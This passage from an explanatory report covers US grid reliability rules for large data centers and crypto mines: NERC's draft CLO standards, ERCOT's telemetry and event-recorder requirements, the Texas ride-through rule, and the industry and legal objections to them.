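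| Converter tests | Manufacturer's laboratory report | Required by ERCOT |
| Evidence of settings | Signed commissioning report and attestation | Required by NERC and ERCOT |
| Computing by type | 150 MW for training, 10 MW for storage and general computing | A planner may ask |
| Measured demand | Power readings taken many times a second during a training run | A planner may ask |
| Firmware | Software versions in the power supplies | A planner may ask |
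| AI chips | Number and model of chips | Nobody asks |
| Users | Companies that rent the computers | Nobody asks |
| AI models | Which models the site trains, for how long and with how much computation | Nobody asks |

A planner could use the first seven answers to simulate the site in detail. The planner would also learn that the site trains AI models, but only because this owner chose to state what the site is used for as well as how it behaves.

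A Texas utility could try to obtain a chip count under its general right to request other information, but it would have little reason to. The number of chips adds almost nothing to a simulation that already includes the site's total load and electrical response. The same is true of information about the site's users and AI models. As part of the governor's audit and the Batch Zero checks, Texas asks some developers about ownership and electricity contracts, but those questions concern who is behind a project and whether it is genuine.

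### The industry's objections

Uptime Institute sees a tension in applying rules designed for power plants to data centers. A power plant has a stable capacity and known electrical characteristics, while data center operators replace their IT equipment every three to seven years. An operator on a five-year cycle might replace a fifth of its servers each year, so the equipment at the site would keep changing.

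The drafts already allow for some of this, since owners can report routine replacements in the regular updates and only a qualified change requires a new study under CLO-001. Uptime also argues that new IT equipment rarely alters a site's electrical behavior. If that is right, most replacements would need no study, which weakens the objection. The burden could still be heavy if a planning coordinator defined a qualified change so broadly that every new generation of chips counted.

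The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, objected more strongly to ERCOT's control over operating sites. The coalition's *PGRR Comments* (2026) proposed removing ERCOT's power to reject a change in behavior at a site already in operation. The coalition also wanted to drop the requirement that ERCOT approve the final model before a new site starts drawing power. ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026) replied that a review without an approval would have "no clear actionable outcome".

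The version the advisory committee recommended keeps both powers, but ERCOT could reject a change only if the site is subject to the ride-through requirements and its model fails to meet them. A data center exempt from those requirements might still need further studies after a change, but ERCOT could not reject the change on that ground.

Developers also depend on manufacturers for much of the data. ERCOT (2026) records that the coalition requested one to two years to develop PSCAD models, because some vendors did not know the software and some component models were proprietary. The coalition also suggested an alternative approach for equipment whose manufacturer had no model available. It wanted PGRR144 to wait for the ride-through rule, and ERCOT agreed to put the two in the right order. According to Kang's June presentation, ERCOT accepts generic models that properly represent a facility's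 performance.

Some opposition came from outside the computing industry. The industrial gas company Air Liquide voted against PGRR144 because the rule extends modeling requirements to factories that do not behave like data centers. It called the cost unnecessary and argued that ERCOT had not shown a need. The objection has some force because the load losses ERCOT cites in support of the rule involved computational loads, but an industrial site on the Texas coast had also dropped load repeatedly.

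Commercial secrecy is harder to resolve, because operators want to keep their workloads private and manufacturers want to protect their control designs. ERCOT's rules treat dynamic data as confidential. Its procedure manual also requires custom models for PSS/E, its main planning program, to be submitted as compiled files, which engineers can run without seeing the source code. This only partly protects the control designs, because the manufacturer must also supply a manual with diagrams of the control logic. Compiling a model also doesn't hide a site's expected use, which the owner must describe in terms a planner can understand.

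## Real-time telemetry, operating instructions and event recorders

Planners use the models and disclosures in CLO-001 to predict how a data center will behave. Operators on duty need to know how much power the site is drawing now, which CLO-002 covers, and engineers investigating a disturbance need detailed measurements of what happened, which CLO-003 covers. Both of these standards are awaiting FERC's approval, but in Texas, ERCOT can already require recorders at any site of 75 MW or more.

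### Telemetry, event recordings and billing meters

Three kinds of instrument measure a large site's electricity use. Telemetry sends readings to a control room every few seconds so operators can balance the grid. An event recorder takes readings much more often and stores them locally for engineers to retrieve after a disturbance. A billing meter adds up the energy the customer uses.

| | Telemetry | Event recorder | Billing meter |
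|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Power, voltage, whether breakers are open or closed | Voltage and current on each phase, times at which breakers open and close | Energy |
| How often | Typically every few seconds | From 30 to several thousand times a second | A total for each interval, 15 minutes in ERCOT's market |
| Where | Usually the substation that supplies the site | The main transformer or the substation | The point where the utility delivers power |
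| Usual owner | The utility | The utility or the site's owner | The utility |
| How long the data last | As long as the grid operator archives them | At least 20 days under most of the rules below | At least until the bills are final |

A billing meter on 15-minute intervals produces 96 readings a day, and telemetry with a four-second interval produces 21,600. A recorder that samples three voltages and three currents 960 times a second would produce almost 500 million. Many recorders therefore save a short recording only when a measurement crosses a set limit, called a trigger. If the trigger settings are wrong, the recorder may save nothing.

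One device can do more than one of these jobs. ERCOT's *Section 6* (2026), the part of its operating guides on disturbance monitoring, accepts protective relays and meters as fault recorders if they meet its specifications. A substation with modern relays may need only new settings and more storage.

### How CLO-002 determines what a site must send

Under the August draft of CLO-002, as Meier summarizes it, each transmission operator, balancing authority and reliability coordinator specifies the data it needs from Computational Load Sites, so there is no universal list of signals. The sites' owners and operators must supply the specified data.

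A grid operator may ask for the data it needs for operational planning analyses, real-time monitoring and real-time assessments. An operational planning analysis studies the conditions expected the next day, while real-time monitoring follows the grid as it runs. A real-time assessment tests whether the grid, in its present state, could withstand the next failure. NERC's existing standards require a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes.

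Uptime Institute, which commented on a preliminary draft, explains that the specifications will set the format, frequency, precision and accuracy of the data. They can require live readings or periodic reports. For a 200 MW data center, a balancing authority might ask for total demand every four seconds and an hourly forecast for the next day. The local transmission operator might ask for the voltage, the position of the main breakers and whether the backup generators are running. In Texas, ERCOT would write one specification as balancing authority and reliability coordinator, and the site could receive another from its transmission operator.

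This flexibility lets a grid operator with dozens of data centers in its area ask for more data than one with a single small data center. It also means a company with sites in several regions may have to build a different data feed for each. Uptime notes that the preliminary draft did not explain how grid bodies should coordinate their requirements, and would prefer a single process that avoids duplicate requests.

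The three tasks also limit what a grid operator can require. An operator could justify asking for advance notice of a 100 MW swing in demand, because it has to balance the swing, but asking which tenant or computing job caused it would be much harder to justify.

In July 2026, PJM and Dominion had to estimate the lost load from changes in demand across a whole area. With live readings from each site, operators could have added up the losses and seen which sites had returned. The total would still have been rough in the first few seconds, because readings from different sites may be several seconds apart. It would also have left out sites below NERC's 50 MW threshold, unless the utility measured them separately.

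### Operating instructions

An operating instruction is a command from a grid operator on duty, not general information or a discussion of options. NERC's existing definition concerns the grid's own equipment. *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026) lists a change that adds Computational Load Sites to the definition.

A transmission operator might instruct a site to hold its demand at 60 MW until a damaged line returns to service. After a large load loss, it might tell a 300 MW site to wait ten minutes and then add no more than 20 MW a minute, so reaching full load would take another 15 minutes. NERC recommended limits of this kind after the first Virginia event. Instructions cannot prevent the initial loss, because a site's equipment reacts to a voltage dip within a fraction of a second.

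According to Meier, the Computational Load Owner must comply with instructions from all three kinds of grid operator. Under the standards that CLO-002 borrows from, a company need not comply with an instruction if it physically cannot, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Meier's summary does not mention an exception, though data center owners would want the same protection, since having to cut load too quickly could leave hot servers without cooling.

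Landlords may find it difficult to meet the duty to comply when their tenants control the servers. Leases would need to give the landlord the right to order a reduction, and tenants would need a procedure for carrying it out.

The Computational Load Operator must be able to speak with its transmission operator and balancing authority, and each of the three must be able to detect a failure of the link. The Computational Load Operator's staff need initial training in handling spoken instructions. Under COM-002, one of the standards the draft draws on, the recipient repeats the instruction back and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct.

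The preliminary draft apparently went further on staffing. Uptime Institute describes a requirement to have at least one certified employee at the facility during a grid event, and to report a list of trained employees to grid operators. Grid events come without warning, so a site would need somebody there around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people working 40 hours each. This would add more cost for a crypto mine that its owner runs remotely than for a large data center that already has staff on every shift. Meier's account of the August draft mentions the training but not the need to have someone on site, so NERC may have dropped that requirement.

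These duties would begin in stages after FERC's approval, since grid operators have to write their specifications before sites can follow them.

### Live data in Texas

How ERCOT receives live data on a large site depends on whether the site has registered as a resource. For a site that hasn't, the main source is the utility, which measures the power flowing through its substation and sends the reading to ERCOT.

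ERCOT (2025) combined the large loads from its interim connection process into one data series for monitoring. A combined series can show that 300 MW has disappeared but not which site disconnected. ERCOT also had information on individual sites, including the two crypto mines that disconnected in December 2023. In that case it lacked details of the fault, which ordinary telemetry is too slow to capture.

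A site that registers as a Load Resource must send more telemetry, through a qualified scheduling entity, the company that represents it in ERCOT's market. The signals include its current consumption, the highest and lowest levels at which it can run, and the status of the breaker that would disconnect it. ERCOT needs the two limits to know how much the site can reduce its consumption. If a 100 MW site cannot go below 30 MW, ERCOT can count on at most 70 MW of reduction.

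A Controllable Load Resource must also adjust its consumption to targets that ERCOT recalculates about every five minutes, so the link has to work in both directions. A data center that joins Batch Zero as a Provisional Controllable Load Resource will probably need a similar link.

### What CLO-003 would record

CLO-003 requires three types of event recording:

- Sequence of events recording logs the time at which each circuit breaker opens or closes.
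- Fault recording captures the waveform of the voltage and current around a short circuit, usually for a second or two.
- Dynamic disturbance recording takes fewer readings per second over a longer period, and can show slower changes such as oscillations.

Investigators need more than one type of record. NERC (2023) explained in its rationale for an older recording standard that engineers can precisely reconstruct a disturbance from breaker times and waveforms measured against a common clock, and that they do not need a recorder at every substation. However, a single recorder can show how far the voltage fell in a neighborhood but not which data centers there stayed connected, which is a good reason for CLO-003 to require recordings at each registered site.

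The duties depend on who owns the equipment. According to Meier, the Computational Load Owner must record breaker operations on its own equipment, including its main transformer, any on-site generation and the devices that help control voltage. Whoever owns the main transformer must provide the fault and dynamic recordings, whether that is the data center, the utility, a distribution company or a power plant. The recorders measure all three phases separately, on the high-voltage side of the transformer or at the common point of connection, so engineers could see the true depth of a voltage dip on a single phase.

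The breaker records would fill some of the gaps in the investigation of July 2024. If the generator breakers closed, engineers would know when the site had started to use its generators. But a UPS can switch to its batteries without operating any of the breakers on Meier's list, so a control that counts voltage dips could move 50 MW to backup power without leaving an entry in the breaker log. The other recorders would show the fall in current, but investigators would still have to ask the owner why it happened.

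#### Clocks and retention

Uptime Institute reports that the preliminary draft required clocks to be accurate to within 1 millisecond of Coordinated Universal Time and owners to be able to retrieve data for 20 days. NERC may have changed both figures before the final ballot in October.

One cycle of a 60-hertz current lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If one site's clock runs 1 millisecond fast and another's runs 1 millisecond slow, their timestamps for the same event can differ by 2 milliseconds. Investigators could still tell which site disconnected first if the two disconnected 10 milliseconds apart, but not if the clocks were wrong by several seconds, even if the recordings were otherwise perfect.

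Twenty days of storage is enough for a major event, since grid operators will ask for the data at once. Smaller losses may go unnoticed for weeks, and by then the recorder may have overwritten the data. Uptime recommends that owners keep recordings of grid events for at least three years. The August draft also requires the company responsible for a failed recorder to restore it and submit a corrective action plan.

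#### Protection settings

CLO-003 also requires each owner to establish a process for developing new and revised protection settings. This could address the lack of coordination that NERC found after the 2024 event, but that depends largely on what counts as protection. NERC normally uses "Protection System" for relays and the sensors, communications and circuits that help them trip breakers. A dip counter inside a UPS might not qualify. Uptime describes the preliminary requirement more broadly, as a regular review of the settings that control how equipment responds to a disturbance. That review would include the counter. An owner could also use the recordings in it to check whether its equipment behaved as intended.

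#### Older data centers

The draft timetable that Wharton presented in July called for data centers already running to install recorders, with 50% compliance within three years and 100% by January 1, 2032. If NERC keeps those dates, some of the sites involved in the Virginia events could still lack recorders in 2031. Utilities can install their own recorders in the meantime, as NERC urged in its Level 3 alert.

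### ERCOT's rules for recorders

ERCOT's rules on recorders already cover large customers, but they do not apply automatically. ERCOT may require fault recorders, breaker recording and phasor measurement units at any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, and at any location where load changed abruptly by 20 MW or more after a fault. A phasor measurement unit continuously measures the size and timing of the voltage and current waves, so it can serve as a dynamic disturbance recorder.

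The utility must ensure that fault and breaker recorders are in place within 18 months and phasor units within two years. ERCOT can extend these deadlines. If the utility decides that an installation is not feasible, it must explain why in writing.

Solar and wind plants face stricter rules:

| | Large customer site | Solar or wind plant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 75 MW or more | 20 megavolt-amperes |
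| When recorders are mandatory | When ERCOT asks for them | Automatically |
| Who provides them | The utility | The plant's owner |
| Fault recording | 960 samples a second for at least 1 second | 3,840 samples a second for at least 2 seconds |
| Accuracy of the fault recorder's clock | 2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Phasor measurements | 30 a second | 60 a second |
| Retrieval period | 20 days | 20 days |

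The figures are for new equipment. Fault recorders from before June 2024 can have lower sampling rates at solar and wind plants. At customer sites, they can have shorter recordings and a 10-day retrieval period. Solar and wind plants that opened before July 25, 2024 have until August 1, 2028 to install the equipment. Those with connection agreements signed after July 25, 2024 need it from the day they are commissioned.

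Under these rules, a small solar farm must have recorders, while a 200 MW data center next to it may have none. CLO-003 would remove much of this difference because it would apply to every registered site of 50 MW or more. Part of its language comes from PRC-028, NERC's recording standard for solar, wind and battery plants.

ERCOT allows phasor units at customer sites a timing error of 2 milliseconds, about 43 degrees of a 60-hertz cycle, although its own definition describes phasor measurement as accurate to about one microsecond. The units must also comply with an IEEE standard that sets much tighter limits, so the discrepancy may have little practical effect.

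#### Triggers

ERCOT reported in 2024 that companies had repeatedly had no data to give it because of inadequate trigger settings. It therefore proposed clearer settings, along with new recording requirements for large loads. At a customer site, a fault recorder that does not run continuously must now start when any of the following occurs:

- the voltage on any phase stays below 85% of normal for at least two cycles, or 33 milliseconds;
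- the neutral current, a sign of imbalance between the phases, exceeds a set limit;
- the current exceeds the equipment's emergency rating, or protective relays trip.

The first trigger would have caught all six voltage dips in Virginia in July 2024, but it would not catch a dip to 95%, which was enough to trip some cooling equipment at crypto mines in Texas.

The minimum settings for fault recorders at customer sites also include no trigger for high voltage, whereas recorders at solar and wind plants have to start when the voltage exceeds 110% of normal. A customer-site recorder with only the minimum settings might therefore miss an event like the second wave of losses in July 2026 unless a relay tripped. Owners can add more sensitive triggers without ERCOT's approval. A phasor measurement unit avoids the problem because it records continuously.

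#### Getting the data

The utility normally has seven days to hand over a recording after ERCOT requests it, and must then keep the data for at least three years. Owners of recorders must check at least every 60 days that usable data are available, or set up an automatic alarm. With manual checks, a failed recorder could miss almost two months of events before anybody noticed. The owner then has 90 days to restore the recorder or give ERCOT a plan for doing so.

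ERCOT is still phasing in the new recorders. Its guide currently requires owners to have installed at least half of them. Amendment NOGRR255 will delete that provision no earlier than August 1, 2028.

### A 100 MW site that drops to 20 MW

Suppose an AI training site draws 100 MW at 138,000 volts, and 80 MW of that load powers servers without a UPS. At 2:02 p.m., a fault on a nearby line lowers the voltage on one phase to 50% of normal for 60 milliseconds. The servers' power supplies disconnect, while cooling and other equipment keep drawing 20 MW. At 2:12 p.m., the servers return to full load. For simplicity, both changes in demand are immediate.

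| Instrument | What it records |
|---|---|
| Billing meter, 15-minute intervals | 11.7 megawatt-hours between 2:00 and 2:15, instead of the usual 25 |
| Telemetry, every 4 seconds | About 150 readings near 20 MW |
| Fault recorder, 960 samples a second | The voltage dip and the fall in current, in a recording that lasts about one second |
| Phasor measurement unit, 30 readings a second | 18,000 readings of each quantity during the ten minutes, plus the moments before and after |
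| Breaker recorder | Nothing, if no monitored breaker opens or closes |

The billing meter adds five minutes at 100 MW (8.3 megawatt-hours) to ten minutes at 20 MW (3.3 megawatt-hours), which gives the same total as a steady demand of about 47 MW. If the drop had begun at 2:10, it would have fallen across two intervals, and the meter would have recorded 18.3 megawatt-hours in each. Nobody could tell from those figures that demand had fallen by 80%.

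The telemetry clearly shows the load drop and return, but it would probably miss the cause. With one reading every four seconds, the chance that a reading falls during a 60-millisecond dip is 0.06 / 4, or 1.5%. An operator would see the load disappear without knowing whether the site had reacted to a fault or the company had paused its training run.

Engineers can distinguish between the two using the fault recorder. It would show the dip on one phase, followed by a fall in current from about 418 to 84 amperes on each phase. If the company had instead paused its training run, the current would have fallen without a fault, and the recorder might not have started. The recording ends long before the servers return, so engineers would need the phasor measurements to see how quickly the load came back.

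An empty breaker log would also be useful if the recorder was working, because it would suggest that the site's main breakers had stayed closed and that the servers' own power supplies had disconnected. It would not show the make of the power supplies or the settings that caused them to disconnect.

These instruments measure the electricity supply to the whole site or large parts of it. Suppose four tenants each used 20 MW of the computing load, and demand fell by 40 MW. The meter, telemetry and recorders at the main connection would give the same readings whether two tenants had stopped or all four had cut their use by half. The landlord might have a separate meter for each tenant, but ERCOT's recorder rules do not require measurements at that level, and Meier's summary of CLO-003 does not include them.

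## Ride-through requirements

The Texas ride-through rule limits when a large data center or crypto mine may stop drawing power from the grid. It is meant to prevent load losses, whereas recorders help engineers explain them afterward. The rule took effect on August 1, 2026, and NERC and PJM are working on similar requirements.

### Ride-through, backup power and curtailment

A site rides through a disturbance if it stays connected during a brief voltage or frequency abnormality and quickly resumes normal consumption afterward. A site whose breakers stay closed but whose servers run on batteries for ten minutes has not ridden through the disturbance, because the grid has lost its load for that time.

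A UPS protects the customer by keeping every server running on batteries through a fault, but the grid can still lose the whole computing load, as happened in Virginia. Backup power is compatible with ride-through if the UPS returns the servers to grid power within a fraction of a second.

Curtailment is a reduction in consumption that a grid operator orders or a customer has agreed to make, so operators can prepare for it. The Texas rule allows for curtailment by exempting a site from riding through a frequency disturbance if it is disconnecting under its utility's emergency load-shedding program or providing a paid grid service that requires it to cut consumption.

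### Which sites the Texas rule covers

ERCOT proposed two linked changes on November 14, 2025. Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request 282 (NOGRR282) contains the technical requirements, and NPRR1308 defines the sites they apply to. The PUCT approved NOGRR282 on July 9, 2026, and published the final text in ERCOT's *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026).

According to *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026), the draft definition of a large electronic load in NPRR1308 covers any site of 75 MW or more where computing accounts for at least half of the demand. A steelworks with a 60 MW data hall and 240 MW of other load would fall outside it. ERCOT also left out hydrogen plants and factories with electronic motor drives, although they connect to the grid through power electronics. It plans a separate rule for other large loads.

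Many data centers and crypto mines are exempt. A site qualifies if it was already drawing power, or had ERCOT's written approval to do so, by November 14, 2025. A site still in development qualifies if, by the same date, ERCOT had approved its study and its developer had signed the connection agreements, provided the required funding and told the utility to start building. A project that did not have to go through ERCOT's interim study process can qualify instead if its utility vouches for it, ERCOT approves the exemption and the project starts drawing power by the end of 2026.

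The customer has to prove that it meets these conditions. An exempt site loses its exemption if it later expands by 75 MW or more.

### The voltage and frequency limits

The voltage limits apply where the utility delivers power to the site, or at a power plant's connection point if the site shares it. A value of 1.00 is normal voltage.

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time the site must ride through | Consumption during the disturbance |
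|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None | Site may disconnect |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1.0 second | Same as before |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No time limit | Same as before |
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 2.0 seconds | May fall in proportion to the voltage |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | May fall in proportion to the voltage, with exceptions |
| 0.35 to below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | May fall as far as necessary |
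| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds | May fall as far as necessary; cooling may disconnect |

Once the voltage is back above 0.90, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its previous consumption. If cooling equipment disconnects during a dip below 0.35, ERCOT subtracts that equipment's load from the total before calculating the 90%.

The exceptions between 0.50 and 0.80 depend on when a developer completes its connection agreements. If the developer completes them before January 1, 2028, a site whose equipment cannot keep drawing power in this range may reduce its consumption as far as necessary, provided it recovers within two seconds. If the developer completes them later, the site must either keep drawing power or briefly transfer its load away. A transferred load must begin returning within 0.25 seconds after the voltage recovers and reach 90% within 0.5 seconds.

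| Frequency (hertz) | Minimum time the site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 63.0 | None |
| Above 61.2, up to 63.0 | 299 seconds |
| 58.8 to 61.2 | No time limit |
| 57.5 to below 58.8 | 299 seconds |
| Below 57.5 | None |

A site must keep drawing current throughout these periods, and its power should stay within 10% of the previous level. Outside the range of 58.8 to 61.2 hertz, it may briefly transfer load if it recovers within two seconds. The load losses in Virginia and on the Texas coast raised the frequency by only about 0.1 hertz, which would give a site no reason to respond.

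If a site's equipment can ride through more than the minimum, any protection that could disconnect the site must allow it to do so. Gravois explains that protection settings should be based on the equipment's actual limits rather than set just outside the ride-through curve.

ERCOT also prohibits controls that switch a site to backup power solely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If equipment limitations make such a control necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips or rises within 90 seconds. The six dips in Virginia in July 2024 occurred within 82 seconds, so a site that just met this minimum would have stayed connected through all of them.

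### One voltage dip at two data centers

Suppose two 200 MW data centers complete their connection agreements in March 2028. Each uses 160 MW for computing and 40 MW for cooling. A nearby fault lowers the voltage to 0.60 for a tenth of a second, and then the voltage returns to 0.95. For simplicity, the second site's cooling keeps drawing 40 MW.

| Time after the fault begins | Voltage | Compliant site | Non-compliant site |
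|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.00 | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.60 | 120 MW | 40 MW; servers on batteries |
| 1 second | 0.95 | 170 MW | 40 MW |
| 2.1 seconds | 0.95 | 185 MW | 40 MW |
| 2 minutes | 1.00 | 200 MW | 40 MW; servers on generators |
| 30 minutes | 1.00 | 200 MW | 200 MW |

The dip falls in the band that requires 0.5 seconds of ride-through. The first site reduces its power in proportion to the voltage, so its current stays the same (120 / 0.60 = 200). Staying at 200 MW would have required 1.67 times the normal current, and the rule allows at most 1.5 times, for no longer than half a second. The site then has until 2.1 seconds to reach 180 MW.

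The second site violates the rule even though its servers keep running. It might comply using the same batteries if the UPS returned the servers to grid power within half a second after the voltage recovers.

If the voltage had stayed at 0.60 for 0.6 seconds, either site could have disconnected, unless its equipment could tolerate more. In a dip to 0.30 lasting 0.1 seconds, both sites would have to ride through but could lose their cooling. Each would then need to return to 144 MW, 90% of its 160 MW computing load.

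The required ride-through time is harder to determine for a fault on a single phase because the final text does not specify which phase's voltage to use when the phases differ. Earlier drafts used positive-sequence voltage, so a dip to 0.50 per unit on one phase would have counted as about 0.83 and required two seconds of ride-through. ERCOT removed that term at the industry's request because UPS units and protection usually respond to individual phases. If the affected phase's voltage is used, the same fault requires only half a second.

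### What happens after a failure

ERCOT first has to determine that a site failed to meet a requirement. The utility must then provide any information it has, and the customer has three deadlines:

- Within 90 days of ERCOT's request, it must find the root cause and report it.
- Within another 90 days, it must submit a plan for meeting the requirements.
- Within a further 180 days, it must carry out the plan once ERCOT approves it. ERCOT can allow more time.

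The process can therefore take 360 days without an extension, and the site may keep operating during that time. But if ERCOT determines that continued operation poses an imminent risk to reliability, it can order the site to disconnect until the customer shows that it can comply. The rule itself sets no fines, but losing its grid connection would probably cost a data center far more than a fine would.

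These investigations would produce the kind of site-level detail missing from NERC's review of the 2024 Virginia event. A root-cause report under the Texas rule might identify the UPS model that switched to batteries, the voltage and delay at which it did so, and how many units had the same setting. The corrective plan would record any changes to settings, firmware or equipment.

However, the customer carries out the investigation itself, and the rule does not specify what either document must contain. A report could therefore fully explain a failure without mentioning what the servers were computing. ERCOT also cannot use this rule to demand such a report from an exempt site.

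Some records exist before any failure. ERCOT required developers who wanted to join its last interim ride-through assessment to complete its equipment survey and submit computer models. Claims for exemption create more records, including the dates of agreements and payments.

### How much load Texas could lose at once

From early simulations, ERCOT estimated that the grid could lose about 2,600 MW of load before its frequency became unstable. GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025) describes simulations with more than 15,000 MW of large electronic loads, in which faults on 345,000-volt equipment could cause load losses above 2,600 MW. ERCOT assumed that the sites followed the ITIC curve, so the results depend on how well that curve represents real equipment.

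In July 2026, an executive at ON.energy, which sells backup power systems to data centers, still used the 2,600 MW figure to warn of a regional blackout (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). ERCOT had already been using a threshold of 3,200 MW for months. ERCOT (2026) describes this as the most load the grid can lose before it risks frequency instability. PJM lost about 3,800 MW in July 2026 with no significant effect on reliability, but the same loss in Texas would have exceeded ERCOT's limit.

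Engineers also tested which ride-through features mattered most. *Status Update* (Kang, 2026) reports that frequency stayed closer to normal when sites kept drawing current during deeper voltage dips, stopping only at 0.50 or 0.20 per unit. This supports the requirement to keep consuming between 0.50 and 0.80 per unit. ERCOT then varied how long sites took to reconnect.

In spring 2026, ERCOT assessed large loads whose operators wanted to start drawing power before July. *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), ERCOT's announcement to the market, identifies four groups that could each lose more than 3,200 MW after a fault, two in West Texas and two in North and North Central Texas. *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) adds that none of the groups was operating above that threshold at the time. For example, a group approved for 4,000 MW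 but drawing only 2,500 MW can lose no more than 2,500 MW. The risk grows as the sites expand, and ERCOT may then have to limit their consumption.

The rule will not remove this risk, because most existing sites and many due to open soon are exempt. ERCOT concluded that new transmission equipment would be ineffective against most of the load losses it tested. It also rejected a proposed service in which other companies would respond quickly to high frequency. Unless the exempt sites' owners voluntarily improve their equipment, the main protection left is to limit those sites' growth or operation.

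### Objections to the technical requirements

The Data Center Coalition opposed "rapid implementation" and asked for a longer process with engineering support. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) also propose specific changes, and ERCOT accepted several of them in its reply, ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 27:

| The coalition's request | ERCOT's answer |
|---|---|
| Exclude cooling, or apply the rule to only 70% of a site's load | Refused, but cooling may disconnect below 0.35 |
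| Require only 0.02 seconds in the deepest dips | Kept 0.15 seconds, but applied it below 0.35 instead of 0.20 |
| Cut the time at high voltage from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds | Cut it to 1.0 second |
| Raise the current limit from 125% to 150% of normal | Agreed |
| Raise the lowest frequency from 57.0 to 57.5 hertz | Agreed |
| Allow dip counters that coordinate with the utility's reclosing | Allowed counters only where equipment needs them, with the six-dip minimum |

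The coalition argued that cooling pumps and fans behave differently from computers and that ERCOT knew too little about them. ERCOT replied that it had not seen much cooling load disconnect in typical events, but that fully exempting cooling could increase the total load lost. ERCOT's compromise seems reasonable for well-designed cooling systems, but some cooling equipment at Texas crypto mines had tripped at a voltage of 0.96 per unit, so the mines' owners may have to change the equipment's settings.

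The coalition justified the 0.02-second limit by estimating that over 90% of faults leave the voltage above 0.35. Only a three-phase fault very close to the site would usually push the voltage lower. ERCOT agreed that such faults are uncommon but pointed out that planners must prepare for them. In the 2024 Virginia event, the voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 for 42 to 66 milliseconds. Under the coalition's proposal, sites where the voltage fell below 0.35 could have disconnected before the utility cleared the fault.

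Damage is a more serious concern at high voltage. The coalition warned that two seconds at up to 1.20 could shorten the life of power supplies, corrupt stored data and cause fires. ERCOT cut the time to one second. Until 2028, it also lets sites disconnect if needed to protect sensitive equipment when the voltage stays above 1.08 for five seconds. It refused to go further because when one group of sites disconnects, the voltage can rise and cause others to disconnect. The second wave of losses in Virginia, four months later, followed this pattern.

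The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, made the most specific argument about cost. According to Utility Dive, it estimated that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per megawatt and said it knew of none that had worked at the necessary scale. After the vote, its director told Webb that members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100 MW mine. These estimates differ widely and come from the industry that would pay. A mine with no UPS may well need expensive equipment, but some data centers could comply largely by changing settings.

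The council also wanted ERCOT to study whether the state's planned $33 billion transmission expansion, new power plants and new market services could solve the problem. In ERCOT's simulations, transmission upgrades did not prevent most of the losses.

The objection that the rule was adopted too quickly has some support. The PUCT approved it less than eight months after ERCOT proposed it, and NERC (2026) reports that nearly all of ERCOT's ride-through events since 2023 involved only crypto mines. But data centers had already caused large load losses in Virginia. ERCOT also met with developers and manufacturers and revised the proposal several times before the vote.

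### ERCOT's authority over customers

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (TIEC), which represents large industrial users, and the Texas Blockchain Council argued that ERCOT cannot regulate electricity customers. State law lists the companies that must follow ERCOT's rules, such as utilities, retailers and power generators. Customers are not on the list, and the two groups concluded that the legislature had deliberately excluded customers. TIEC proposed turning the requirements into guidance and letting utilities set binding terms for their own customers.

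In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of April 24, ERCOT based its legal response on another part of the same statute, which gives it the duty to "ensure the reliability and adequacy of the regional electrical network" without naming particular kinds of company or equipment. ERCOT argued that a list of companies that must obey its rules does not prohibit rules for others, and that Texas courts do not treat such omissions as decisive when the result would be unreasonable. It rejected leaving the matter to utilities because a load loss affects the frequency of the whole grid, which utilities do not manage.

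ERCOT also gave examples of rules that already apply to companies missing from the list, such as the scheduling entities that represent power plants and customers in the market. This example is weak because, as TIEC pointed out, market participants agree to follow ERCOT's rules when they join. The large-load connection process is a closer comparison because it already requires customers who are not market participants to provide information, pay fees and respect limits on their demand.

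ERCOT also cited a provision that protects manufacturing from its rules except where reliability requires interference. It reasoned that the provision would be pointless if ERCOT had no power over customers. But the provision refers to manufacturing associated with an "industrial generation facility", so even on TIEC's reading it could serve to protect factories from the side effects of rules for their own power plants.

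TIEC warned that ERCOT's reasoning would let it choose which air conditioners homeowners use. ERCOT called this a straw man, saying that home air conditioners do not create the same risk and that any such proposal would need its own justification. This reply answers the policy concern but does not identify a clear legal limit.

PUCT staff instead argued in a memo that ERCOT needs only delegated authority, which the commission would grant by approving the rule. On this view, the dispute is partly about the PUCT's own powers. The Data Center Coalition had also questioned those powers, but after the vote it said the PUCT, rather than ERCOT, should have set the requirements.

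The commissioners approved the rule 5–0. TIEC said the rule did not affect its members, but that it would sue if ERCOT imposed requirements that did. ERCOT's planned rule for other large loads could therefore lead to a court case even if nobody challenges this one.

### Whether the cutoff date makes the rule retroactive

The power company Vistra, the developer Intersect Power and the Texas Blockchain Council objected that the rule would apply retroactively. The rule took effect in August 2026 but exempts only projects that were far enough along by November 14, 2025. A developer who signed an agreement in February 2026 would have to comply even though they designed the site before the rule existed. Vistra proposed moving the exemption cutoff to July 10, 2026.

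ERCOT replied that the rule does not penalize anything a site did before August 2026. It could have applied the requirements to every site from then on, and it called the exemption a concession to developers. It added that nobody could reasonably expect such a serious risk to remain unregulated.

The reply is legally persuasive, but it is less clear whether the date is fair. ERCOT published its proposal on November 14, so later developers had notice that requirements were coming. However, they could not know the final details, several of which ERCOT changed in the spring.

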